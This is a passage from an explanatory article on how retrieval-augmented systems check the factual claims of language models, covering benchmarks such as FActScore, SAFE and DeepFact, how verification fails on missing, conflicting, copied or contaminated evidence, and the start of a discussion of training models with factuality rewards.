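A judge who can look up a quotation doesn't need to know the fact beforehand. *Retrieval-augmented verification* extends this to any claim. A system searches for documents, and a model judges the claim against their text. A model that never learned the capital of Kazakhstan can still reject "Almaty" after reading an article that names Astana. The method depends on the system finding the right passage and the model reading it correctly.

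### From a sentence to a verdict

Suppose a model writes "Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club on 14 August 1991". Most systems check it in roughly these steps, each of which can lose information.

1. Split the text into *atomic claims*, statements small enough to be true or false on their own. A good split gives "Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club" and "Oasis played their first gig on 14 August 1991". A bad one gives "Oasis played at the Boardwalk club" and "Oasis played on 14 August 1991". Without the word "first", both claims could be true even if the original sentence is false.
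2. Make each claim understandable without the rest of the text. If the model had written "they first played there in 1991", the system would have to restore the band and the club, and it could pick the wrong ones.
3. Write search queries. "Boardwalk gig 1991" may find concerts at the seaside, so the query also needs the band's name. A query that includes "14 August" may favour pages that give this date over pages that give another.
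4. Fetch passages. The search may find a long article about Oasis but pass on only the paragraphs about their albums.
5. Label each claim as supported, contradicted or undecided. A passage about a gig in August 1991 that doesn't call it the band's first leaves the claim undecided, but a careless reader may accept it.
6. Combine the verdicts. If the club is right and the date is wrong, a system that reports the share of supported claims gives the sentence 50%. A system that requires every part to be right rejects it.

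The date of the check can matter too. "Kazakhstan's capital is called Nur-Sultan" was true in 2020 but not in 2023. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) therefore tell the checker which date to assume. They also separate claims that directly answer the user's question from side remarks. All six models they tested were 4 to 12 percentage points less accurate on direct answers than on side remarks. An average over all claims hides this gap because side remarks are much more common.

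### FActScore

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, turned this procedure into a widely used score for long texts:

score of a text = atomic claims that the source supports ÷ all atomic claims in the text.

A model's FActScore is the share of claims in each response that a chosen source supports, averaged over the requests the model doesn't decline. The score depends on the source and gives every claim the same weight. It also ignores omissions, so a model can raise its score by writing only a few safe sentences.

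Min and colleagues asked three systems for biographies of 183 people and paid freelancers to check every claim against the English Wikipedia. The share of claims supported was 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT, and 71.5% for PerplexityAI, which searches the web before it answers. Two people labelled the same tenth of the data and agreed on 88–96% of those claims. Checking cost about $4 per biography, or roughly 10 to 15 cents for each of its 26 to 41 claims.

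The researchers then replaced the freelancers with a model. One of their tests gave ChatGPT the same claims with and without passages from Wikipedia.

| Writer of the biographies | Score from people | Score from ChatGPT, no documents | Score from ChatGPT, with Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.5% | 82.1% | 47.6% |
| ChatGPT | 58.3% | 90.1% | 65.1% |
| PerplexityAI | 71.5% | 74.8% | 72.3% |

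Without retrieved documents, ChatGPT labeled 90% of the claims in its own biographies as true, although Wikipedia supported only 58%. It also ranked PerplexityAI, the most accurate of the three systems, last. With retrieved documents, it ranked the systems correctly, and its scores were all within 7 percentage points of the human scores.

A checker's average score can be nearly right even when many of its verdicts are wrong, because false acceptances and false rejections cancel out. A checker that guessed at random would give every model 50% and come within 7.5 points of the human score for InstructGPT. Min and colleagues' best automatic checkers came within 2 points of the human score for each model, but PerplexityAI required a different checker from the other two. Such checkers are more useful for comparing models than for deciding whether a particular claim is true.

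PerplexityAI's score also shows that a system can have access to a source and still use it poorly. In a sample of 30 of its unsupported claims, 13 each contradicted a single sentence in Wikipedia. Its citations gave readers little guidance, since they appeared on 36.0% of supported sentences and 37.6% of unsupported ones.

### SAFE and its human comparison

In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind introduced SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which uses Google Search instead of a fixed source. A language model splits the response into claims, rewrites vague ones, drops those irrelevant to the question, and searches several times for each remaining claim before judging it.

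The score that goes with SAFE also rewards a response for containing enough facts. Let *S* be the number of supported claims, *N* the number of unsupported ones, and *K* the number of facts that a reader would want. Then

precision = *S* / (*S* + *N*), recall = min(*S*/*K*, 1),

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If no claim is supported, F1@K is zero. *HalluLens* (2025) explains that *K* is based on the answer length people prefer. The choice of *K* can change the score considerably. A response with 40 supported and 10 unsupported claims has a precision of 80%. If *K* is 64, its recall is 62.5% and its F1@K is 70%. If *K* is 100, as in *FactAlign* (2024), recall falls to 40% and F1@K to 53%.

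VentureBeat reported that SAFE agreed with human raters on 72% of about 16,000 facts. The researchers re-examined 100 of the disagreements and found that SAFE was right in 76 of them. If this sample is typical, SAFE was right and the raters wrong on about 21% of all the facts (0.28 × 0.76), while the raters were right and SAFE wrong on at most 7%. SAFE cost about a twentieth as much as human raters.

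That is good evidence that SAFE beat these raters, but it doesn't establish how accurate SAFE is. Nobody re-examined the 72% of cases where the two agreed, and both may have been wrong in some of them. The raters' labels came from the FActScore project, where they could use only Wikipedia, so some of their apparent mistakes may be facts that Wikipedia leaves out. But the restriction to Wikipedia may not explain many of the mistakes. When *FactAlign* replaced Google with Wikipedia in SAFE, the number of supported claims per response still had a correlation of 0.93 with the original count, and the number of unsupported claims had a correlation of 0.82.

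*Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that agents with fact-checking tools matched the reference labels for long factual answers more often than human annotators did. But in the same study, changing only the prompt and the method of reading the reply raised GPT-4o's agreement without such tools from 63% to 78%. The apparent benefit of searching can therefore depend heavily on how well the researchers set up the model that doesn't search.

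### Agents that search repeatedly

SAFE checks claims against short excerpts from search results. Newer systems work as agents that read what they find and then decide whether to search again. One of them, FIRE, either gives a verdict or writes another query after each search.

Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, tested such systems on 621 claims from "deep research" reports, long documents that AI agents compile from many sources. Their own agent, DeepFact-Eval, first reads the whole report to understand the claim. It then searches, summarises the documents it finds, and runs follow-up queries on each document for details the summary left out. It repeats this until it has enough evidence or runs out of budget. All the systems in the table used GPT-4.1.

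| System | Accuracy | Share of supported claims accepted | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 55.9% | 40.6% | Negligible |
| FIRE | 58.5% | 58.3% | Negligible |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 98.9% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | 76.3% | 89.0% | $0.21 |
| DeepFact-Eval, five claims at a time | 77.9% | 88.2% | $0.30 |
| DeepFact-Eval, one claim at a time | 83.4% | 88.2% | $1.16 |

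Judging by the paper's figures, about 60% of the claims are supported, so a checker that accepted everything would score slightly higher than SAFE and FIRE. GPT-Researcher comes close to doing that, accepting nearly all the supported claims and about three quarters of the unsupported ones. Allowing it more searching raised its cost to $0.28 per claim and left its accuracy at 68.3%, so the follow-up questions probably helped DeepFact-Eval more than the amount of searching did. With GPT-5 instead of GPT-4.1, DeepFact-Eval reached 87.2%.

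The labels in this test may favour DeepFact-Eval. Working alone, specialists with PhD-level training correctly judged only 60.8% of a hidden set of claims from their own fields. Huang and colleagues therefore had agents challenge the specialists' labels and let the specialists decide which challenges to accept. After three rounds, the specialists were right on 90.9% of the hidden claims. But two of the three challengers were versions of DeepFact-Eval, so the final labels may share some of its mistakes.

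The agent also did well on two older test sets, agreeing with 84.6% of the labels in SciFact, a set of biomedical claims, and 82.0% of those in Factcheck-Bench. After the researchers re-examined the disagreements, they raised its estimated accuracy to 94.7% and 93.0%. They did not re-examine the agreements in the same way, so their procedure could not correct labels that wrongly counted in the agent's favour.

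A dollar per claim is expensive for a text with dozens of claims, so other researchers have tried to reduce the cost:

- *VeriFastScore* (2025) describes a small model that extracts and checks all the claims in a text in roughly one pass. It is 6.6 times as fast as VeriScore, an earlier tool that uses separate steps.
- *EAVer* (2026) trains an 8-billion-parameter model to decide when to search. It needs about 3 searches per text, compared with almost 16 for VeriFastScore.
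- FaStFact, as *ElementCheck* (2026) describes it, searches less by first letting the model settle the claims it is confident about.

FaStFact can skip the search when a model has high confidence in its answer, which brings back the weakness of self-checking. If the model has high confidence in the false claim that Almaty is the capital of Kazakhstan, it may skip the search that would have corrected the error.

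An article written by a model can cost far more to check than to write, unlike a sudoku, which is easier to check than to solve. In *VEX-Bench* (2026), a test of checking misinformation written by models, two cheap models produced an article for about a tenth of a cent, while an agent needed over 20 cents to check it. Web searches made up about two thirds of the checking cost on average.

### Bad splits, failed searches and misread evidence

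A wrong verdict can start at any step. Splitting is the hardest step to assess, because none of these studies counts how many wrong verdicts began with a bad split. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) points out that FActScore's method of extracting claims is specific to biographies. It also cites an objection from VeriScore's developers that SAFE's relevance check discards many verifiable claims. *EAVer* reports that most earlier search-based systems became much worse at extracting claims when given unfamiliar kinds of text. Huang and colleagues avoid the problem by judging whole sentences, so a single wrong detail makes the sentence count as unsupported.

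The other two causes are easier to separate if researchers know which passages should settle each claim. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) used 293 claims from three collections for which annotators had already marked the evidence. FEVER and FEVER 2.0 contain claims based on Wikipedia, and AVeriTeC contains real claims that professional fact-checkers had examined. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen model judged each claim after reading up to eight passages.

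At first the researchers searched only small collections of evidence that annotators had marked, so that almost any search would succeed. The model still got 78 of the 293 claims wrong. Annotators had marked evidence for 62 of those 78, and the model had received all of it in 56 cases. The system had left out part of the evidence in two cases, and the other four were technical failures.

Many of the errors were refusals to decide. In 33 cases the system answered "not enough information" even though the model had all the evidence for a definite verdict. The model gave that answer itself in 15 of these cases, and automatic safety rules overturned its verdict in the other 18. For example, one rule triggered a special review of any claim that reported what somebody had said. It was applied to "35% of revenue goes to states" because it treated "states" as a verb.

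The model's verdict could also contradict its reasoning. Given a passage showing that Labor Day honours workers' contributions, the model correctly reasoned that a claim denying this was false, but gave the verdict "supported". A safety rule detected the mismatch, but could only change the verdict to "not enough information".

Next, the researchers searched all of Wikipedia, about 21 million passages, for the claims in the two FEVER sets. Accuracy fell from 81% to 62% on FEVER and from 74% to 57% on FEVER 2.0. The combined results for the two sets suggest that the drop was not caused by more frequent search failures.

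| | Small collections | All of Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Claims for which the model received all the marked evidence | 127 of 128 | 109 of 128 |
| Correct verdicts on those 128 claims | 101 | 101 |
| Correct verdicts on 65 claims labelled "not enough information" | 49 | 14 |

The search missed more evidence in Wikipedia than in the small collections, but this had no net effect on claims that the evidence could settle. Other passages may have served just as well, or the model may have relied on its memory. The whole loss came from claims that the model should have left undecided. In the small collections, the model often found nothing on the subject and correctly declined to decide. Wikipedia nearly always has something related, and the model treated related passages as proof. Some of these verdicts may even be right, if Wikipedia contains evidence that the annotators missed.

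On AVeriTeC, accuracy fell from 65% to 36% when the researchers replaced the annotators' written answers with archived web pages. Failed searches are a more likely cause here, because the archive held all the pages the annotators had cited for only 39 of 99 claims, and the search returned all the cited pages for only six. But the drop also includes the extra difficulty of reading web pages instead of written answers.

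More searching did not solve either problem. On the full collections, an agent that chose its own searches used 8 to 11 model calls per claim, compared with about one for a single search, but showed no clear gain. A follow-up on 714 new Wikipedia claims found no clear gain either. Small differences are hard to detect in this experiment because the model sometimes gave different verdicts for identical requests.

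The two tests pose different problems, so this result doesn't necessarily conflict with DeepFact-Eval's success. DeepFact-Eval checked claims from research reports, which often depend on details spread over several long documents, and GPT-4.1 could query each document about those details. Pavlíček and colleagues used a much smaller model and mostly simpler claims. If the first search already finds the necessary evidence, a second search can't correct the model's misreading of it.

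### The same checker with and without documents

Testing a checker on the same claims with different documents shows how much of the difficulty came from missing knowledge. Niwa and colleagues did this with 1,738 claims from answers to Japanese questions about misleading social media posts. The table shows macro-F1 scores for four of their six models. Macro-F1 averages performance over the three verdicts with equal weight.

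| Model | No documents | Up to ten pages, including the right one | The right page only | The exact passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Swallow | 0.444 | 0.458 | 0.569 | 0.691 |
| LLM-jp-4 | 0.485 | 0.624 | 0.670 | 0.752 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.549 | 0.700 | 0.701 | 0.770 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.600 | 0.705 | 0.718 | 0.753 |

Providing the exact passage raised every model's score by at least 0.15, so much of the models' difficulty came from missing information. Given the passage, Llama-3.1-Swallow scored only 0.08 below GPT-5.1. When the models had to find the passage among ten pages, the gap grew to 0.24, and Llama scored hardly better than with no documents. Having to choose among pages barely lowered the scores of GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 5, but both still scored lower when they read a page instead of the exact passage.

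The scores without documents probably understate how much factual information the models have learned. Almost a third of the claims are labeled "not enough information", which means only that the documents annotators saw didn't settle the claim. A model that has learned that such a claim is true gets no credit for labeling it true.

Surrounding text can also mislead a checker that has good evidence. When Niwa and colleagues added the original question and the full answer to the exact passage, LLM-jp-4 labelled 93% of claims as supported, up from 54%, apparently because it treated the answer as evidence for the answer's own claims. The two commercial models were much less affected.

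A stronger model can do better without documents if the search is poor. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same prompt with different evidence, including results from a one-off search and a repeated search. The one-off search ranked documents by the words they shared with the claim, and the repeated search let the model ask for a second round.

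| Evidence | AVeriTeC (63 claims) | ClimateCheck (55 claims) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 69.1% |
| One search | 38.1% | 60.0% |
| Repeated search | 47.6% | 56.4% |
| Evidence chosen by annotators | 87.3% | 70.9% |

With ideal evidence, Opus gave only four more correct verdicts on AVeriTeC and one more on ClimateCheck, differences that could easily be due to chance in such small samples. Missing knowledge explained very little of the difficulty, perhaps because Opus had already learned about these claims in training. After a single search, it gave 27 fewer correct verdicts on AVeriTeC. Opus probably judged whether the documents settled the claim instead of relying on what it knew. If so, many of its verdicts were reasonable given the useless documents it had.

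Usmanova and colleagues conclude that retrieval is the main bottleneck. This is convincing for their search method, but not for fact-checking in general. Pavlíček and colleagues found the opposite when evidence was easy to find. The labels in the study are also uncertain. Two models reviewed 40 verdicts counted as errors, and both classified 38% as either debatable or labeling mistakes.

Retrieved documents can help a model more when it has less stored knowledge. In the same study, they improved accuracy on AVeriTeC by 22 points for Llama 3.1 8B and by 7 points for the 70-billion-parameter version. But on ClimateCheck, where the system had to match informal social media posts with scientific abstracts, the documents lowered both models' accuracy by about 20 points or more.

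Better search can help even a small model. *ClaimCheck* (2025) describes a system based on Qwen3-4B that searches the live web and scores 76.4% on AVeriTeC, slightly better than two systems built on much larger models, which scored 75.2% and 72.4%. Without evidence, Qwen3-4B scored 52.0%, less than the roughly 60% a checker would get by calling every claim false.

Retrieved documents help most when they already contain the verdict. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, which uses six ratings from "True" to "Pants on Fire". Standard models had a macro-F1 of only about 0.1 to 0.3 from memory, and built-in web search brought moderate gains. With summaries of PolitiFact's own articles, GPT-4o reached 0.90. But each summary ended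 with PolitiFact's rating, so a model only had to find the right summary and copy the rating. This is useful when someone repeats a claim that professionals have already checked, but it doesn't test whether a model can check a new one.

### Hard to find, easy to confirm

Search makes finding a fact like the capital of Kazakhstan almost as easy as checking it. One search answers the question, so somebody who already has "Astana" as a candidate answer saves almost no work. Other facts are hard to find even with search, but easy to confirm once somebody proposes an answer.

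*Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) describes BrowseComp, an OpenAI test with 1,266 questions written to be hard to solve but have short answers that are easy to verify. The question writers confirmed that ChatGPT, with and without browsing, and an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research agent could not solve them.

Some questions are hard to answer, but their answers are easy to check. One might ask for a band that formed in 1991, included two brothers, changed its name before its first gig, and played that gig in a club that has since closed. Oasis is famous enough to come to mind, but a little-known band with the same history would be very hard to find, because each clue fits many bands and no single page is likely to list every band that fits all four. Checking four clues for each of 5,000 bands could take up to 20,000 lookups, whereas checking one proposed band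 takes four.

This is like checking the sudoku from the first section, except that the checker uses documents instead of rules. It can confirm each clue separately without already knowing about the band. Suppose an agent finds the right answer on 30% of its attempts, and a checker with access to search accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Out of every 100 attempts, the checker would accept 27 right answers and 7 wrong ones, so 79% of the accepted answers would be right, compared with 30% of all attempts.

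The 10% may be optimistic, for the same reason that models struggle to reject their own errors from memory. When an agent that searches for these clues is wrong, its answer will usually fit three of the four, so the checker must look up every clue. Even a band that fits all four may be wrong if another band fits them too. The checker can confirm the clues in a few minutes, but to rule out every other band it would have to repeat the long search it was supposed to avoid.

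## Missing, conflicting and contaminated evidence

A search can only return what somebody has published, so even a flawless search may not settle a claim. There may be no pages on the subject, or the pages may contradict each other, contradict what the checker has learned, or all be false.

### When the search finds nothing

Suppose a village school near Almaty opened in 1962. A search may find no evidence for that date or for an invented one, such as 1958. A checker that treats "not found" as "false" will correctly reject 1958 but also wrongly reject 1962. It will make this mistake most often with facts that few people have written down.

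Saeed and Razniewski (2026) show in *LLMpedia* how large the effect can be. They had GPT-5 mini write about a million encyclopedia articles from memory, starting with the engineer Vannevar Bush and moving on to the subjects linked in each article. Another model then compared claims from a sample of the articles with Wikipedia and gave each claim one of three verdicts. The verdicts in the table cover only subjects that have a Wikipedia article.

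| Links away from the first article | Subjects with a Wikipedia article | Supported | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92% | 84.6% | 1.1% | 14.4% |
| 4 | 67% | 72.6% | 1.4% | 26.0% |
| 6 | 51% | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% |

With only two verdicts, the apparent error rate would rise from about 15% to 44%, although Wikipedia contradicts only about 1% of the claims at each distance. Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the model does not state more falsehoods about obscure subjects. That conclusion is too strong, because Wikipedia can refute an invented detail only if it covers that detail, and it covers fewer details of obscure subjects. The third verdict shows that the share of true claims at six links could be anywhere from 56% to 99%, but it doesn't narrow that range.

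How strongly a failed search counts against a claim depends on how likely the search was to find support if the claim were true. Suppose half of all claims are true and searches never find support for false ones. If searches find support for 95% of true claims, as they might for claims about capital cities, a claim without support has about a 5% chance of being true (0.05/1.05). If they find support for 20%, as they might for claims about village schools, the chance is about 44% (0.8/1.8).

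A failed search is conclusive only if the source covers everything the question asks about. Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, tested whether models apply this rule. One question was whether any paper at a conference had a certain phrase in its title. If the official index of all titles lacks the phrase, the answer is "no". If the phrase is missing from only the top 20 search results, or from an index of the main track alone, the question stays open. With a plain prompt, Qwen3.5-9B wrongly answered "no" to 37% of the open questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 to 41% and Gemma-4-12B to 76%.

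The models did worst when only the type of source implied that a list was incomplete, as is usual in a web search. Telling them to answer "unknown" when in doubt mostly replaced one kind of error with another. For Qwen, wrong "no" answers fell from 27% to 13%, but needless "unknown" answers rose from 13% to 31%.

### When sources disagree

A checker can resolve some conflicts, such as when some pages name Nur-Sultan as Kazakhstan's capital and others name Astana, by comparing the pages' dates with the date the claim refers to. But *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) reports that Wallat and colleagues found larger models could explain a relevant difference in time without consistently applying it to their final answer.

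If the dates don't explain the conflict, a checker can consider who published each page. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models two conflicting tables about an invented person, place or organisation, each attributed to an invented source. Most models favoured government agencies over newspapers, and both over private individuals and social media users. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers.

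Repetition could overturn this ranking. When the researchers showed a social media user's table twice and the government's table once, all 13 models shifted towards the user's version, by an average of 30 percentage points. The shift was 34 points when two different users gave identical tables, but only 6 points when a single table named both users as its sources. The models were therefore responding mainly to the repeated text and much less to the number of sources.

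News articles often repeat each other. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) found a near-copy from another outlet for at least 19% of 200,000 English news articles, usually because the two outlets used the same news agency, had the same owner or bought the same content. The researchers then showed four models false claims about invented people, supported by invented news reports. The table gives the share of these claims that each model accepted.

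| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three reports in different words | Three copies and a note that they share one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% |

The two smaller models treated copies as confirmation and ignored the note. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the note but overreacted. It accepted a single report 64% of the time, and three copies of that report are equally strong evidence, but with the note it accepted no claims, including true ones. All four models accepted true and false claims about invented people at nearly the same rates, because they had only the reports to go on.

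Simply counting reports works even worse. In a simulation by Metales and colleagues, one to three independent sources reported each true claim, while each lie came from one source and was copied ten times. A rule that accepted any claim with three reports accepted every lie but only a quarter of the true claims. A rule that required two independent sources, and used software to spot copies, still accepted 57% of the lies and only half of the true claims. The software missed 8% of copies, and one missed copy was enough to count as a second source. With ten copies, the chance of missing at least one is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57%.

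Counting each source only once can also be a mistake, because two reports based on the same source may each add something. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) calculates how many independent reports three agreeing reports from one source should count as, assuming each is right 65% of the time. They count as three if their errors are unrelated, 1.7 if the correlation between errors is 0.3, 1.3 if it is 0.6, and one if the reports are exact copies.

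The researchers then told models to count each source once. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed this instruction almost perfectly, so when the errors were unrelated, their probability estimates went from nearly exact to typically about 21 percentage points off. The same instruction made Claude Haiku 5.5 less accurate when errors were unrelated and more accurate when the reports were copies. Anyone writing such an instruction therefore needs to know how the reports are related.

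A model that can recognise when papers share a source may still count them as independent evidence. Krishna and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 on medical claims, including one that the drug erenumab reduces migraines. When asked directly, the model identified the independent trial in all ten attempts. But when it weighed the evidence in a separate session, it counted a second paper from the same trial as independent support in all five attempts. The same thing happened with all three medical claims in the original test. On two later claims, telling the model to group papers by trial reduced the error from four in five attempts to none.

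### When a document contradicts what the model has learned

When a document contradicts what a model has learned, the conflict alone does not show whether the document or the model is wrong. A model that has learned that Almaty is the capital of Kazakhstan should change its answer after reading a page that names Astana, but a model that has correctly learned that it is Astana should keep its answer after reading a page that names Almaty.

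Metales and colleagues tested some claims that falsely contradicted facts models know, and others that updated known facts and counted as true in the experiment. The table shows how often models accepted each kind of claim, first with no report and then with three differently worded reports.

| Model | False claims, no report → three reports | True updates, no report → three reports |
|---|---|---|
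| phi4 | 7% → 25% | 5% → 28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6% → 51% | 6% → 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6% → 31% | 6% → 41% |

The reports made the models more willing to accept both kinds of claim, so the models became easier to mislead as well as more open to correction. The two increases were similar except in Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Earlier experiments seemed to conflict on whether models answer from documents or from memory. In a 2021 experiment, researchers replaced a name in a passage, and models kept their stored answer 47% of the time. In a 2024 experiment, models followed a fluent passage written to support the wrong answer 96% of the time. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares the two and attributes the difference to the quality of the evidence. Quantity matters too, since models gave their stored answer less than 4% of the time in a third study that supplied 50 to 100 passages.

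The same model can rely too much on a passage in one task and too little in another. *Three Regimes* reports that when GPT-5.2 should have answered from memory, its accuracy fell from 89.2% to 33.7% if it also saw a plausible passage that contradicted what it had learned. *Task Matters* (2025) reports that when the task was to answer from the passage, GPT-5.2 lost about 31 points if the passage contradicted its stored knowledge. *Task Matters* also found that models rely more on memory when a passage is less plausible, which protects them from absurd errors but makes them less likely to accept a surprising truth.

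A false document may be most dangerous when it doesn't conflict with what the model already believes. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models adopt a source's error more often if they already considered that answer plausible. For example, if a model already favours the wrong answer Almaty and finds a page that names Almaty, there is no conflict to prompt a further check.

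### False pages and circular confirmation

False pages already affect what chatbots tell their users. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tests leading chatbots on false claims spreading in the news. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten chatbots repeated such claims 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025. Its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that the rate was still above 28% for eleven chatbots in January 2026. These rates don't apply to ordinary questions, because NewsGuard chooses false claims that already circulate online.

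Better access to information may have contributed to the increase. Between the two earlier tests, developers connected chatbots to the web and made them decline fewer questions. *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (Axios, 2025) reports that both changes made chatbots more useful for some questions but also led them to spread more falsehoods. Error rates varied widely in August 2025. The Decoder gives rates of 10% for Claude and 17% for Gemini, while Perplexity, which had rejected every false claim a year earlier, repeated almost half.

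A subject that nobody else has written about is especially easy to contaminate. In 2024 a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, published false material about "bixonimania", a skin condition they had invented. Futurism reports that within weeks Gemini and ChatGPT described the condition as real, and that peer-reviewed articles later cited the fake studies. No honest source contradicted the studies, because people had no reason to write about a disease they had never heard of.

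A model can also create false confirmation for its own guesses. If a model guesses that the village school opened in 1958, somebody may copy the guess onto a travel site. The next checker to search for the date then finds that page and accepts 1958 as confirmed. But the page isn't evidence, because it would show 1958 whatever the true year was. Many independent pages would outweigh such an error about a well-known fact, but the travel site may be the only result for the school, so a claim that should have stayed undecided is counted as supported.

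*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) found that citations of papers that don't exist have spread widely through the research literature, and warns that they may multiply once they are in print. It describes citations as among the easiest hallucinations to detect, because large databases list the papers that exist. A missing entry is strong evidence that a cited paper doesn't exist, but this check would become less reliable if databases began to list invented papers because other articles had cited them.

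AI-written pages can come to dominate search results without any visible loss of accuracy. *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (Yu, Kim and Kim, 2026) reports simulations in which models wrote articles based on ordinary web pages. When these articles made up 67% of the available pages, they filled about 80% of the top ten search results, yet the accuracy of the final answers stayed close to 70%. Because the articles drew on the same few originals, a checker that found ten pages in agreement might have found only two or three independent sources.

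### Choosing sources, tracing claims and abstaining

The simplest defence is to search only sources approved in advance. Saeed and Razniewski did this in a second check, using 133 selected websites. Of 433 subjects without a Wikipedia article, 311 had usable evidence on these sites, and 42% of the claims about those 311 stayed undecided. Restricting the search this way excludes many unreliable pages, but also much of what is known about obscure subjects.

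A search system can instead rank pages by quality. When Yu and colleagues added deliberately false articles to their simulation, those articles took up 14–24% of the top ten results under a method based on matching words, but less than 0.1% when a language model ranked the pages. The same model offered no protection against the fluent articles based on real pages, which there is little reason to exclude on grounds of quality.

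Schuster and colleagues tried to make the checker itself less sensitive to repetition. They trained a small Gemma model further and prompted it to consider credibility, which reduced the effect of repetition by 78–79% and kept at least 72.5% of the model's original preference for official sources. However, the value of that preference depends on whether sources are labelled correctly. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* found that a text's claimed source changes how much weight models give it, even if nothing confirms that the text came from there.

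Tracing reports to a common origin deals with copies more directly. Metales and colleagues inserted claims into 15,084 real news articles and showed models only the earliest report from each group of copies. Without this filtering, phi4 accepted between 57% and 67% of lies, and Llama 3.2 accepted between 56% and 62%. With it, phi4 accepted 9% when the copies were exact and 14% when they were reworded, while Llama accepted 7% and 9%. The share of truths accepted also fell, by 2.4 points for phi4 and 10 for Llama.

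The researchers tried to recognise reworded copies by looking for reports that added few new names, dates or figures to an earlier one. This method caught 91% of one model's rewrites, but only 17% of articles in which journalists reworked a shared source, because journalists usually add details. Tracing copies also can't expose separate outlets that agree to publish the same lie.

If neither approach settles the claim, the checker should abstain, but models often don't. Schuster and colleagues let 13 models choose "can't be answered" when two unattributed tables conflicted, and 8 of them gave it an average probability below 10%. Pavlíček and colleagues report that no system scored above 0.1 at recognising insufficient or conflicting evidence in a 2025 competition on AVeriTeC, the collection of real-world claims from the previous section. Stronger systems may do better, since the organisers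 allowed only open-weight models on a single graphics processor and about a minute per claim (*The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*, 2025).

Training can teach a model to abstain, but the examples must resemble what a search returns. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, trained a small model to answer "not enough information" when the evidence field was empty. It did this perfectly, but failed on all 54 test claims where the evidence was related to the claim but did not settle it, calling most of them supported. After training on related but insufficient passages, it identified 69% of such passages as insufficient.

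A checker that abstains until it is certain will leave most obscure facts undecided. To decide more, it has to judge which sources to believe, and Schuster and colleagues argue that no ranking of sources is right in every context. They mention a 1951 study in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. A rule that ranks newspapers above individuals would get this case wrong, and a checker would have to know who Oppenheimer was to see why.

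Knowing a good source is often easier than knowing the fact. A person who has forgotten Kazakhstan's capital can still expect the country's government to name it correctly, and can rely on the same source for thousands of other facts. But it may take a specialist to know which journal is careful about a rare disease, or which local historian is reliable on a village school. A checker without that knowledge can find one source that gives the date as 1958 and another that gives 1962, and have no good reason to prefer either.

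## Training a model on its own factual checks

The checks described so far leave the model unchanged, so the next person to ask the same question may get the same error. A developer can also use a check's verdicts to train the model:

1. The model writes several answers to a question.
2. A checker scores each answer.
3. Training makes the high-scoring answers more likely and the low-scoring ones less likely.
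4. The process repeats with other questions. In *online* training, the updated model writes the next answers.

Training a model on its own factual checks can reduce errors in three ways. The model may recall a stored fact more reliably, for example by answering "Astana" on 95% of tries instead of 60% when asked for the capital of Kazakhstan. It may learn to abstain when it is unsure. It may also learn a new fact, but only if the checker has information from outside the model.

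Suppose a model has learned only that somebody's birthday is in autumn. If it writes eight answers, at least one will be the right date about 8% of the time. A checker with a reference answer can recognise and reward this lucky guess, which teaches the model the date. A checker that has learned only the season would score all eight dates the same.

Even a well-informed checker adds facts only about the training questions, and researchers usually test on other questions. If a model answers more of the test questions correctly without documents, it is probably recalling stored facts better or guessing more often.

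### Confidence or Wikipedia as the reward

*Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) compared a reward based on a model's confidence with one based on Wikipedia. Llama-1 7B wrote ten short biographies of each of 296 well-known people. For each of 150 medical conditions, it also wrote six answers to each of six questions.

Both methods split each text into atomic claims. The Wikipedia method scored a text by the share of its claims that the subject's article supported. The confidence method turned each claim into a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?", and had Llama-1 answer it 20 times. The claim's score was the share of answers that matched the most common one. The researchers then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring text in each pair on the same subject, and tested them on other subjects, 59 people and 50 conditions.

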